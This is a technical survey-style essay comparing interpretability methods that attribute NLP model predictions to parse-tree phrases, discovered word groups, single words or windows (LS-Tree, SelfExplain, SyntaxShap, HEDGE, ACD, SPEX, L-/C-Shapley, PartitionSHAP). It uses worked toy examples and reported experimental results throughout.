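The value of "very good" is therefore the sum of the dividends of "very", "good" and the phrase itself. This v is a score for the phrase, not the model's output on masked text. The parse has the second role, determining which units get scores.

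The method satisfies axioms that game theorists usually apply to the value of a group rather than to how that value is divided among its members. No phrase has a negative value, and the whole text has the value 1. A phrase is worth at least as much as any phrase inside it, and at least as much as the sum of any non-overlapping phrases inside it. These properties hold because the values are sums of nonnegative dividends. Another axiom requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, even if their implementations differ.

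These axioms suit a measure of importance better than a measure of direction. "Not" and "good" push a sentiment classifier in opposite directions, yet both raise the value of the phrase that contains them. Because the method takes the absolute value of the gradient, a reader has to check the gradient's original sign to see which way a phrase pushes the classifier.

The dividends also contain less information about interactions than their name suggests. All the words move along one path, so the gradient in the direction of "very good" is the sum of the gradients for "very" and "good", apart from a scaling factor. Interactions still affect the result, because the gradient for "good" changes as "not" moves away from its baseline. But the dividend for "very good" doesn't separately measure what the two words do together, whereas LS-Tree measures this by running the model on that phrase.

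### A classifier trained with its phrases

REAT and Integrated Directional Gradients explain networks that are already trained. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) instead adds explanatory layers to a classifier and trains everything together. It uses two transformers from 2019, RoBERTa and XLNet. Its units, called concepts, are all the non-terminal nodes of a constituency parse.

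The transformer first produces a vector for every word. Averaging the vectors of a phrase's words gives the phrase vector uⱼ, while a special summary token supplies the vector u_S for the whole sentence. The classifier calculates its label probabilities from u_S. A "local" layer then scores each phrase by comparing the two vectors:

$$s_j=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_v\,[g(u_j)-g(u_S)]+b_v\bigr),\qquad r_j=p(c)-s_j(c)$$

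Here g is a simple non-linear function, c is the predicted label and p(c) is the probability the classifier gave it. Rajagopal and colleagues interpret sⱼ as the prediction without phrase j. If the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.95 and sⱼ gave it 0.40, the phrase's relevance score rⱼ would be 0.55.

The transformer processes the entire sentence before the layer averages anything, so the vector for "good" in "not very good" may already reflect the "not". Because this calculation removes no words, it avoids running the model on broken text. But sⱼ is then a learned estimate of what the classifier would do without the phrase, and the method never checks that estimate by removing the phrase.

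A second, "global" layer stores every phrase from the training texts and retrieves the five or ten most similar to the sentence vector. For a review that "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the retrieved phrases included "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". Rajagopal and colleagues call such phrases influential, but similarity alone doesn't show that the classifier would have behaved differently if it had been trained without them.

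Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in three label predictions: the classifier's own, one made from the sⱼ, and one made from the retrieved phrases. Adding the extra layers lowered accuracy only once across five datasets, by 0.2 points for XLNet on a question-classification task. On film-review sentences with two labels, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 94.6 per cent for XLNet and from 94.8 to 95.1 per cent for RoBERTa.

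The parse again does the second job. Building the phrases into the model doesn't guarantee that their scores are faithful, because the final label comes from u_S alone. Deleting both layers after training would leave the label for every text unchanged. The phrases influence how the transformer learns, but their scores do not determine any particular prediction. Faithfulness therefore depends on whether a side layer of the model accurately describes the main one, instead of whether an outside explainer does.

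This is harder to answer because the training objective rewards the sⱼ for jointly predicting the correct label, even though a phrase counts as relevant when its sⱼ gives that label a low probability.

Rajagopal and colleagues compared the local and global layers' labels with the XLNet classifier's. On the film-review sentences, the local layer's labels matched the classifier's with an F1 score of 96.6 per cent, and the global layer's matched completely. However, all three outputs are trained on the same labels, so they could agree without using the same evidence. In a more informative test, deleting the highest-scoring phrases from 50 sentences reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 14 per cent, but the test did not compare this with deleting other phrases of similar length.

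They also trained a separate BERT classifier on only the extracted phrases. Its accuracy was 0.84 with the local phrases and 0.93 with the global ones, compared with 0.90 for the full text. They suggest that the global phrases help to disambiguate the input. Another possibility is that the global phrases reveal the prediction of the more accurate classifier that selected them from its training data. In either case, the test measures how much the phrases reveal about the label, and the original classifier may have used other information to predict it.

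Small changes in wording can also change the local explanation. For "it's a very charming and often affecting journey", the top phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". When "very" was removed and "of people" was added to the end, the top phrases became "of people" and "charming and often affecting". The retrieved training phrases stayed the same. Part of the change in top phrases is unavoidable with parse-based units, since the two sentences have different nodes.

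A stricter design would calculate the label directly from the phrase scores. These scores would then account exactly for the final step, but they would still be computed from phrase vectors that contain information from the rest of the sentence.

### A dependency tree for next-word prediction

SyntaxShap returns to masking and uses the parse only to choose which coalitions of words to run. Amara and colleagues remove a word by setting the attention it receives to zero, so the explainer needs no mask token. Suppose the model must predict the word that follows "Old dogs chase cats". In the dependency tree that restricts the coalitions, "chase" is at level 1, "dogs" and "cats" are at level 2, and "old", which depends on "dogs", is at level 3.

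SyntaxShap adds each word to the permitted coalitions from higher levels, and to those at its own level that don't yet contain it.

| Word | Level | Contexts in which the method adds the word |
|---|---|---|
| chase | 1 | no words |
| dogs | 2 | no words; chase; chase cats |
| cats | 2 | no words; chase; dogs chase |
| old | 3 | no words; chase; dogs chase; chase cats; dogs chase cats |

A word's score is the unweighted average of the changes it causes, so the score for "old" averages five changes and the score for "chase" rests on one. Amara and colleagues consider words near the top of the tree the syntactic foundations of a sentence, and their variant SyntaxShap-W favours these words by dividing each word's score by the word's level in the tree. Yet the root verb is the only word that the method never tests together with other words, so "chase" would score zero if it affected the prediction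 only in combination with "cats".

The same happens to any word whose effect depends on words below it. Suppose the value is 1 when "old" and "dogs" are both present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each word is 0.5. SyntaxShap assigns 0 to "dogs", because none of its three contexts contains "old", and 0.4 to "old", because two of its five contexts contain "dogs". The modifier gets all the credit for a joint effect, and the scores sum to 0.4 instead of 1.

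Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their scores need not add up to the model's output. This is because of the restriction on coalitions. Their appendix attributes it to the non-linearity of language models, but Shapley values add up for any value function. They also note that two words with identical effects are guaranteed identical scores only when they are at the same level.

The method saves computation time. With a balanced tree, the number of steps grows exponentially only with the number of words per level, not with the length of the whole sentence. Even so, Amara and colleagues tested it only on single sentences of at most 15 tokens without punctuation. If the model splits a word into several tokens, each token becomes a separate node at the word's level, which widens that level and lengthens the calculation.

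An error in the parse can change the scores considerably. If the parser attached "old" to "chase" by mistake, "old" would move up to level 2 and appear in two of the contexts for "dogs". Both words would then score 0.4, although the model had not changed. Amara and colleagues warn that spaCy, the library they use for parsing, sometimes produces links that linguists would dispute and is less accurate outside English. They recommend SyntaxShap only for English sentences without convoluted grammar.

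### The coalitions that each tree permits

A constituency parse divides the same sentence into [[old dogs] [chase cats]]. LS-Tree would run the model on the tree's seven nodes, which are the four words, the two phrases and the whole sentence. SyntaxShap also runs the model on six of these, but never on "old dogs" by itself. Owen values computed over the constituency tree are closer to SyntaxShap, because they also test words in several contexts. Both methods use 12 of the 16 possible coalitions, counting the empty one, but they leave out different sets of four.

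| Method | Coalitions it never runs |
|---|---|
| SyntaxShap, dependency tree | old dogs; old cats; dogs cats; old dogs cats |
| Owen values, constituency tree | old chase; old cats; dogs chase; dogs cats |

SyntaxShap's dependency rule preserves the core of the sentence by leaving out every combination of two or more words that lacks the main verb. The constituency rule used for Owen values preserves phrases by leaving out every combination that breaks up both phrases at once. Neither rule guarantees natural text. SyntaxShap includes "old chase cats", which separates an adjective from its noun, and the Owen calculation includes "old dogs cats".

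Some of this difference comes from SyntaxShap's use of levels rather than from the dependency tree itself. An explainer that grouped each word with everything below it in the tree would restore "old dogs" as a unit, but not "chase cats", because "dogs" is also below "chase". SyntaxShap and the GrammarSHAP method of Mosca and colleagues differ in the kind of tree, the rule for forming coalitions, and the units that get scores, so comparing the two methods would not show whether the tree was responsible for a better result.

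A parser that produces both constituency and dependency trees from one analysis would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could switch trees while keeping everything else the same, without two parsers disagreeing about the sentence. *DPH Parser* (2026) describes a constituency parser whose grammar rules mark the head of every phrase, so that dependency links can be derived from the phrase structure. The paper also explains that dependency parsing is usually chosen in practice because it is efficient and fits easily into other software, although constituency structures are better for showing hierarchy and scope. Scope matters for explanations of negation because it determines which words a "not" applies to.

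### Few successors in 2025 and 2026

Few of the newest explainers appear to take their units from a parse of ordinary text. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (January 2025) describes two explainers of generated text that rely on spaCy: SyntaxShap and MExGen, which can split its input into sentences, phrases or words. SCAR also scores constituents, but only to train chat models.

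Research on programming code has kept closer to the idea of taking units from a parse. A programming language's grammar normally gives a valid program exactly one tree, so an explainer doesn't face the uncertain parses that arise in English. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, ASTrust, that attaches confidence values to the nodes of a program's syntax tree. These values measure how sure a model is of a piece of code, not how much that piece contributed to an output, so they are not attributions.

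Vitale and colleagues' own method, FeatureSHAP, calculates Shapley values for larger parts of the input. In a request for code, these might be the task description and each requirement the code has to meet. In code given as input, they might be method signatures or blocks. The researchers choose parts that are meaningful to developers, so a part of a prompt need not be a node of any parse.

They also wrongly describe SyntaxShap as treating "descending order" as one unit in the prompt "sort the list in descending order". SyntaxShap scores the two words separately and never runs the model on just those two words.

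The newest model in the original tests of REAT, SelfExplain and SyntaxShap is Mistral 7B, from 2023. The methods can't simply be rerun on a current chat model, partly because of their designs. REAT needs a recurrent state that a standard transformer doesn't have, SelfExplain needs a classifier that its users can retrain, and SyntaxShap needs much more computation when many words share a level of the tree. GrammarSHAP is easier to adapt because it requires only inputs and outputs. A developer would have to choose a replacement for the mask token and convert each answer into a number, a conversion that MExGen already performs.

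## The case for groups found in the model's own behaviour

Critics of parse-based units argue that an explanation should show which words a particular model treats together, and that a parse tree cannot show this because it is based on the sentence alone. If a model has learned to combine words wrongly, an explanation that imposes the correct tree can make the model look as if it combines them correctly.

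Two invented models show how this can happen. The first has the values used so far for "not very good". The second has learned that the word pair "not very" signals a bad review, but not that "not" reverses an adjective.

| Words present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| very good | 3 | 3 |
| not very good | −2 | −2 |
| not very | −1 | −5 |
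| not good | −2 | 1 |

The first five rows are the nodes of the tree [not [very good]], and both models give the same score to each. LS-Tree runs the models only on these nodes, so it would give both the same word scores and the same interaction scores. A reader would see a strong negative interaction at the top of the tree and conclude that both models reverse "very good", but the second model would score "not good" as positive. Owen values over the same tree would give "very good" a score of 1 in both models, and only the separate scores of "very" and "good" would differ between the models.

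Real classifiers make comparable mistakes. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) describe a positive film review that BERT classified correctly but an LSTM misclassified. Using their method, HEDGE, they traced the difference to the LSTM's failure to combine "never" and "fails" as BERT had. A parse may have no node containing only those two words. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", a sentence from *SPEX* by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), a standard parse joins "fails" to "to impress" before adding "never".

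### Merging upwards from single words

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, build the tree from the network's internal calculations. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), scores any group of words by splitting every value inside the network into β, the part that comes from the group, and γ, the part that comes from everything else. The two parts always add up to the original value.

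The split starts with the word vectors and moves through the network layer by layer. Where a layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, the method multiplies both parts by W and divides b between them according to their size. With u = Wβ and z = Wγ as the two multiplied parts, the group's new β is

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=u+b\cdot\frac{|u|}{|u|+|z|}$$

Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. ACD applies it to β alone and assigns the rest of the ReLU's output to γ. For example, if β is 2 and γ is −3, their sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. β stays 2, so γ becomes −2. The group's score is the value of β after the last layer, and calculating it takes about as long as one run of the model.

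ACD begins by scoring every word and adding the highest-scoring ones to the tree. It then forms candidate groups by joining one neighbouring word to each group it has just added. It ranks these candidates by how much the extra word raises the group's score, adds the best to the tree, and repeats these steps until the tree covers the text.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with "not very good", where ACD first forms "very good" and then adds "not", as the parse does. The invented values of the first model give the same result when used in place of ACD's own scores. "Good" enters first with 2, and "very good" follows because "very" adds 1. But the tree depends on the label as well as the model. Here the groups are ranked by their support for a positive label. If ACD ranked them by support for a negative label, "not" would enter first and "not very" would be the first phrase to form.

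In the example in Singh and colleagues' main text, an LSTM wrongly classified a film review as positive. ACD found a positive group, "a great ensemble cast", and a negative one, "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The output became positive only when the two joined. Singh and colleagues state that earlier methods could not have detected this. However, the groups join between the sentence's subject and predicate, where a parse also has a node, so LS-Tree could have located the same error. The example supports scoring groups of words, but it doesn't show that discovered groups are better than grammatical ones.

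### Cutting downwards at weak interactions

HEDGE starts with the whole text as one span. At each step, it considers every possible cut in the current spans and makes the one whose two pieces interact least. Dividing a text of n words into single words takes n − 1 cuts. HEDGE scores each new piece by running the model on that piece alone and subtracting the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the predicted label.

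The interaction between two pieces a and b is

$$\phi(a,b)=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\bigl[f(S\cup\{a,b\})-f(S\cup\{a\})-f(S\cup\{b\})+f(S)\bigr]$$

Here f is the probability of the predicted label when padding replaces the missing words. S runs over all sets of neighbouring spans, and M is the number of those spans plus two, for the two pieces. Chen and colleagues leave out more distant spans because the number of model runs would otherwise grow exponentially. They assume that words usually interact most strongly with their neighbours.

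When HEDGE makes its first cut, there are no neighbouring spans, so the interaction is the value of the whole text minus the values of the two pieces.

| Cut | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| not / very good | −2 − (−1) − 3 = −4 | −2 − (−1) − 3 = −4 |
| not very / good | −2 − (−1) − 2 = −3 | −2 − (−5) − 2 = 1 |

A rule that cuts where the interaction is smallest in magnitude would choose "not very / good" for both models, unlike the parse. This is the right result for the second model because it shows "not very" as a group, which the parse does not.

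The result is less convincing for the first model. The cut "not very / good" separates "good" from "not", an interaction of −3, and from "very", an interaction of 1, and it breaks up the three-way interaction of −1. The total is only −3 because the positive interaction offsets part of the negative ones. The parse's cut breaks up the same −3 and −1 but leaves "very good" whole. If the rule added up the sizes of the interactions and ignored their signs, the total would be 4 for the parse's cut and 5 for the other. For the second model, these totals would be 4 and 1. This stricter rule would therefore agree with the parse for the first model but not for the second, although calculating it requires the value of every coalition.

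Chen and colleagues describe HEDGE as cutting at the weakest interaction, but their formula picks the lowest signed value, so it treats a strongly negative interaction as weaker than zero. The sign also depends on the predicted label. The prediction for "not very good" is negative here, which reverses the signs in a classifier with two labels. The first model's interactions become 4 and 3, and HEDGE would cut "not very / good". If the classifier leaned far enough towards positive to label the phrase positive despite the same interactions, they would stay at −4 and −3, and HEDGE would cut "not / very good", as the parse does. HEDGE's formula is certain to match the smallest-in-size rule only when no interaction is negative.

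### Phrase scores averaged over other contexts

Both ways of building a tree depend on how well the method scores a group. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that ACD's β still depends on words outside the group, for instance through the division of the constant b. If the score for "good" already reflects the "not" beside it, comparing it with the score for "not good" won't show what combining the words added. They therefore want a phrase's score to stay the same when its surroundings change.

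Their Sampling and Occlusion method (SOC) approximates this by changing the surroundings many times. A small language model proposes replacements for the ten words around the phrase. SOC runs the classifier on each altered sentence twice, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place, then averages the differences over 20 altered sentences:

$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\bigl[s(p,c_k)-s(\text{padding},c_k)\bigr]$$

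where s is the classifier's output, p is the phrase and cₖ is the k-th altered context.

In the first model, removing "very good" from "not very good" raises the output from −2 to −1, so the leave-one-out score of "very good" is −1. Suppose SOC replaces "not" with a word that has no effect in 18 samples and draws "not" again in the other two. The score of "very good" becomes (18 × 3 − 2 × 1) / 20 = 2.6. The explanation then shows the output turning negative where "not" joins the phrase.

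Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) does the averaging inside the network. At each activation function σ, it calculates the group's new β as the average of σ(h) − σ(h − β), where h is the function's input in each sampled context. SCD needs access to the model's internals, unlike SOC, which needs only its outputs.

Neither SOC nor SCD determines where the groups are, so advocates of parses can use SOC as easily as their critics can. For film reviews, Jin and colleagues took the phrases from constituency parses, and SOC's scores for BERT agreed better with human sentiment ratings of those phrases than ACD's did. For TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, they used ACD's merging procedure with SCD's scores. This showed that an LSTM recognised siblings in one sentence from "a sister", a comma and a person's name.

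Averaging over contexts also means that a score of 2.6 describes what "very good" typically does in this model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence turns their task into one of global explanation. If the model handles the phrase unusually in one sentence, the other contexts will dilute that effect. This fits poorly with the requirement that an explanation show how the model reached a particular prediction.

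### Groups with gaps

The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes ACD and HEDGE as methods that focus on adjacent words. Ordinary constituency parses also group only adjacent words, but some words that belong together are separated by others. In "She gave the idea up", "gave" and "up" together mean "abandoned". The smallest constituent containing both is "gave the idea up", so its score also includes the effect of "the idea". Similarly, in "The plot is neither clever nor funny", the smallest constituent containing "neither" and "nor" also includes both adjectives. Some parsers can produce constituents with gaps, but the ones used by LS-Tree and GrammarSHAP don't.

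The phrase "not very good" has a third possible cut, which separates "very" from "not … good". The first model gives both "not very good" and "not good" a value of −2 and gives "very" a value of 0, so the interaction across this cut is −2 − 0 − (−2) = 0, weaker than across either of the other two cuts. Neither the parse nor HEDGE can make this cut.

A method by Ju and colleagues (2023) allows groups of non-adjacent words. According to *PE* (2024), it first scores single words with LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for masked versions of the text, then builds the hierarchy by enumerating word combinations. This search is much larger than one over unbroken spans, since a 20-word sentence has 210 such spans but 1,140 combinations of exactly three words. *PE* criticises the lengthy computation and offers a faster method based on hyperbolic geometry, which it tests with BERT.

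### Sparse interactions in larger models

Recent methods make this search manageable by assuming that only a few interactions have much effect. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, expresses the model's output f(S) as a sum with one term for each possible group T:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

The coefficient F(T) shows how strongly the output depends on the units in T as a group. For the first model, the coefficient of "not … good" is −0.875. The other three groups of two or more words each have a coefficient of magnitude 0.125. A method that kept only the strongest group would therefore keep "not … good", whose words are not adjacent.

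To find the large coefficients without trying every group, SPEX uses masks that make each measurement a mixture of many coefficients. When only one coefficient in a mixture is large, shifting the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies the units in its group. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, as radio receivers do to recover a message from noise, and treats the small coefficients as noise. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the measurements and searches the remainder for more groups.

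SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, while earlier methods that calculated every interaction could handle about 20. Kang and colleagues tested it with DistilBERT on film reviews and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions about longer texts. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly judged the statement "You should not pull the lever" to be false 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found a group of four words that pushed the model towards this error: two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". These words belong to the standard version of the puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. The two occurrences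 of "trolley" and the word "pulling" are in three different sentences, so only the top node of LS-Tree's joined trees would contain the whole group.

Finding groups this way takes many model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 20,000 for 100 units, and introduces a method that needs about a tenth as many for equally faithful explanations. The method masks random sets of units, runs the model, and fits a series of small decision trees that predict the output from the mask. It then converts the trees into coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the paper's tasks.

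ProxySPEX relies on the tendency of strong interactions to contain smaller strong ones. Butler and colleagues examined 20 inputs each from sentiment analysis and image captioning. When they dropped one unit from a strong interaction, the smaller group was also strong more than 80 per cent of the time on average. They call this structure hierarchical, but it need not form a parse-like tree. For example, "not very", "not good" and "very good" could all be strong parts of "not very good", but no single tree has nodes for all three.

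Even with these reductions, discovery takes more model runs than scoring the nodes of a parse. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for a text of n units. A text of 512 words would therefore take 9,216 to 36,864 runs, while LS-Tree would need at most 1,023. Using sentences as units takes fewer runs (1,792 to 7,168 for a text of 128 sentences), but the researchers still choose the units beforehand. Sarpong and Commey point out that hierarchical methods extend easily to large language models but require someone to decide the granularity in advance.

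Studies from 2026 support the assumption that few interactions matter, at least in open-weight models of moderate size. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled the interactions from 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset and found that most were close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern for models including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. According to the same paper, few interactions should matter if the model does not rely on interactions among very many units and its output responds monotonically to masking. The trolley example fits the first condition, since four words is still a small group.

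*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions closely reproduced a model's outputs for all masked versions of an input. The number of interactions a reader would have to examine grows quickly with the length of the text. Three per cent of the possible groups is about 30 for a text of ten units and more than 31,000 for one of 20.

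### The reply from advocates of parses

Supporters of parse-based units can accept that models sometimes group words ungrammatically and still doubt that these methods find the right groups. A 20-word sentence has more than 1.7 billion possible binary trees. HEDGE builds one of them and never revisits a cut, so a poor first cut affects everything below it. A parser can also err, but its errors don't depend on noisy measurements of the model being explained.

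Those measurements can change the groups. The first model's two contiguous cuts have interactions of −4 and −3. Suppose the padding had distorted the phrase values, and the true value of "very good" was 2.4 instead of 3 and that of "not very" was −0.4 instead of −1. The interactions would then be −3.4 and −3.6, and the smallest-in-size rule would choose the other cut. Searching many groups makes this problem worse, because the groups that look strongest tend to include those whose strength the method has overestimated.

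Chen and colleagues encountered such errors when they tried a version of HEDGE that merges upwards. In "a waste of good performance", the upward version joined "waste" and "good" only at the top, while the downward version found "waste of good" at an intermediate step. They explain that the lowest level has the most pieces and therefore the largest errors, which accumulate as the pieces merge. HEDGE and ACD, which are both meant to show the model's own groups, also gave different accounts of the same LSTM prediction. HEDGE found that "bravura exercise" turned "in emptiness" positive, but ACD missed this interaction.

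Readers may also struggle with the groups. In HEDGE's example, the most important phrase is "waste of good", which stops before the noun that "good" describes. Chen and colleagues limited phrases to five words in their study with human readers because HEDGE and ACD can select very long ones. HEDGE's explanations got the best results in that study. Kang and colleagues warn that working through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues find interactions harder to read than single-unit scores. Overlapping groups are especially hard to display because a reader can't open one phrase to find the next inside it.

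The original objection still stands, because the second invented model would still match the first at every node of the parse. Advocates could detect the difference with little extra computation by also running the model on a few coalitions that the tree leaves out. For example, LS-Tree's word scores predict −2.5 for "not very" in both models, but the first model actually outputs −1 and the second outputs −5.

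## The case for words, windows, sentences and user-chosen spans

An explainer that computes Shapley values for single words also runs the model on "not very" and "not good", the two combinations that the parse tree leaves out. Its scores therefore differ between the two invented models, one of which reverses "very good" while the other has only learned to treat "not very" as a bad sign. The table gives Shapley values for three choices of unit.

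| Scored units | Model that reverses "very good" | Model that has learned "not very" |
|---|---|---|
| not / very / good | −2.83 / 0.17 / 0.67 | −3 / −1.5 / 2.5 |
| not / very good | −3 / 1 | −3 / 1 |
| not very / good | −2.5 / 0.5 | −4.5 / 2.5 |

The parse units, in the middle row, get the same scores in both models, but the word "very" scores 0.17 in one and −1.5 in the other. Since "very" alone changes nothing in either model, a reader who sees −1.5 has reason to look at the words around it.

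Scoring words also lets readers choose the groups afterwards. In the model that reverses "very good", adding up word scores gives −2.67 for "not very" and 0.83 for "very good", while scoring those groups directly gives −2.5 and 1. Both sums are within 0.17 of the direct scores, so a reader who distrusts the parse can group the words differently and add up the same scores. A reader given only the score of 1 for "very good" can't recover the scores of its two words.

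### Model runs for a 20-word sentence

The drawback of exact word scores is the number of model runs. Most alternatives save runs by trying only words that stand close together.

| What the explainer runs | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| Every coalition of words | 1,048,576 |
| L-Shapley, two neighbours on each side | at most 320 |
| PartitionSHAP, exact, on a balanced tree | 300 |
| Every span | 210 |
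| L-Shapley, one neighbour on each side | at most 80 |
| C-Shapley, spans of up to four words | 74 |
| Every node of a parse tree | at most 39 |
| Every three-word window | 18 |

The counts for word coalitions and PartitionSHAP include the empty text. Using a parse requires few model runs, but so does using short spans, and running all 210 spans covers every node of every ordinary constituency parse the sentence could have. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to use a parse instead of trying all coalitions, but a weak reason to prefer it to windows.

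### Coalitions of neighbouring words

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, assume that distant words affect each other less than close ones. Their L-Shapley method (L for "local") calculates an ordinary Shapley value for each word, but only within its neighbourhood N_k(i), which contains the word and up to k words on each side:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{|N_k(i)|}\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq N_k(i)\\ i\in T}}\binom{|N_k(i)|-1}{|T|-1}^{-1}\bigl[v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

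All words outside T are masked, including those outside the neighbourhood. C-Shapley (C for "connected") goes further and considers only unbroken spans U that contain the word:

$$\tilde\phi_i=\sum_{U}\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\bigl[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of entry orders in which word i completes the span before either word bordering the span enters. A span at the edge of a text has fewer bordering words, so its share is larger. Removing a word from the middle of a span leaves two separate pieces, and C-Shapley avoids running the model on them together by assuming that their joint value is the sum of their separate values. If the neighbourhood covers the whole text, the result is the Myerson value, which game theorists use when only connected players can cooperate.

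Both shortcuts distort the scores in the model that reverses "very good".

| Method | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −2.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | −2 |
| L-Shapley, one neighbour on each side | −1 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| C-Shapley, whole phrase | −2.33 | −0.83 | 1.17 | −2 |

"Not" and "good" are two words apart, so with k = 1 neither is in the other's neighbourhood. L-Shapley therefore misses most of the effect of "not", and its scores add up to a positive total, although the model scores the phrase as negative. C-Shapley assumes that "not good" is worth −1 + 2 = 1, although the model gives it −2, and attributes the difference to "very", the word that connects the other two.

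A wider neighbourhood would fix the L-Shapley scores, but the number of model runs rises quickly as it widens. In the sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", Chen, Song and colleagues name "heartwarming" and "entertaining" as the words that matter most for scoring "not". "Entertaining" is three words away from "not", so including it requires k = 3, or up to 64 model runs per word.

The expected error is provably at most 4ε for L-Shapley and 6ε for C-Shapley. Here ε is an upper bound on how much distant words can reveal about a word once its neighbours are known, whether or not the label is also known. The C-Shapley bound also requires a similar condition on the words that a span leaves out. Long-distance negation and reference are likely to make ε large.

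Their experiments allowed four model runs per word, enough for L-Shapley with one neighbour on each side and for C-Shapley with spans of up to four words. They masked the top-scoring words in 1,000 test texts per dataset and measured how far support for the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on a convolutional classifier of film reviews, and both methods beat LIME and two sampling methods for Shapley values on a convolutional classifier of news. On an LSTM that sorted questions by topic, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and L-Shapley did poorly, probably because the LSTM had learned to recognise longer sequences of words. These small classifiers predate BERT, so the results don't establish that four neighbouring words are enough for a transformer.

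The version of C-Shapley in those experiments fits word scores to span values by weighted least squares. Jianbo Chen and Michael Jordan, who co-wrote the C-Shapley paper, later built LS-Tree on a similar fit, using parse nodes instead of short spans. For "not very good", the two methods cover the same groups of words, except that C-Shapley also includes "not very". That extra span is enough to separate the two invented models, which get identical scores from LS-Tree. Without the weights, C-Shapley's fit scores "not", "very" and "good" at −2, 0.25 and 1.5 for the model that reverses "very good", and at −3, −0.75 and 2.5 for the other.

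### Windows as scored units

L-Shapley and C-Shapley use nearby words to choose coalitions but still score single words. A window can instead be a unit with its own score. Two-word windows split "not very good" into "not very" and a leftover "good". "Not very" changes the output by −1 when it is added first and by −4 when it is added after "good", so its Shapley value is −2.5. "Good" changes the output by 2 when it is added first and by −1 when it is added after "not very", so its Shapley value is 0.5.

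These windows happen to reveal the model that has learned "not very", where they score −4.5 and 2.5. They are less helpful for the model that reverses "very good", because the score of 0.5 for "good" doesn't show that "very good" alone was worth 3. On this phrase, the parse is more helpful for the second model than for the first.

The grouping depends on where the counting starts. If the first window contained only one word, the windows would be "not" and "very good", the same units as in the parse. Three-word windows divide "The critic liked the old film" into "the critic liked" and "the old film". Adding "yesterday" at the front changes the windows to "yesterday the critic", "liked the old" and "film". A good parser would keep "the old film" together in both sentences.

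Overlapping windows avoid this problem because a window starts at every possible position. A 20-word sentence has 18 three-word windows, and removing them one at a time takes 18 runs plus one for the full text. However, most words belong to three windows, so adding up the scores would count those words three times. The windows also can't be players in a Shapley calculation, because removing one removes parts of its neighbours.

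Windows are predictable and need no parser. They have equal lengths, so one can't score higher than another just because it has more words. But many windows are fragments such as "liked the old", which a reader has to complete before the score means much.

### PartitionSHAP's token tree

PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default explainer for text, gets its tree from SHAP's text masker, which splits the text with the model's own tokenizer and clusters the tokens without using a parser. The explainer scores each half of this binary tree both with the other half masked and with it present, then repeats the procedure inside each half. SHAP's documentation describes the results as Owen values, while the code in its *Simple California Demo 2.0* labels them "binary Winter values", after the version of Owen values for nested groups.

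On a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Users can cap the runs below that number, and the explainer then stops before it reaches every token. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, credit then often stays on the inner nodes, which suits text because an unbroken chunk can sensibly share a score. This may be why Mosca and colleagues found PartitionSHAP fast but too coarse for details within a sentence.

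The masker needs only a tokenizer, so PartitionSHAP works on any language or format the model accepts. Users can also supply their own tree. A user who converted a constituency parse into binary merges could therefore compare it with the default token tree, using the same explainer, masking and number of runs.

### Where parses break down

The case for words and windows is strongest on text that differs from the edited prose most parsers are trained on. A review such as "not good would not watch again" has no punctuation, and a parser that misses the break after "good" may return a phrase that runs across it. An explainer would score that phrase like any other, and the display would not mark it as a mistake.

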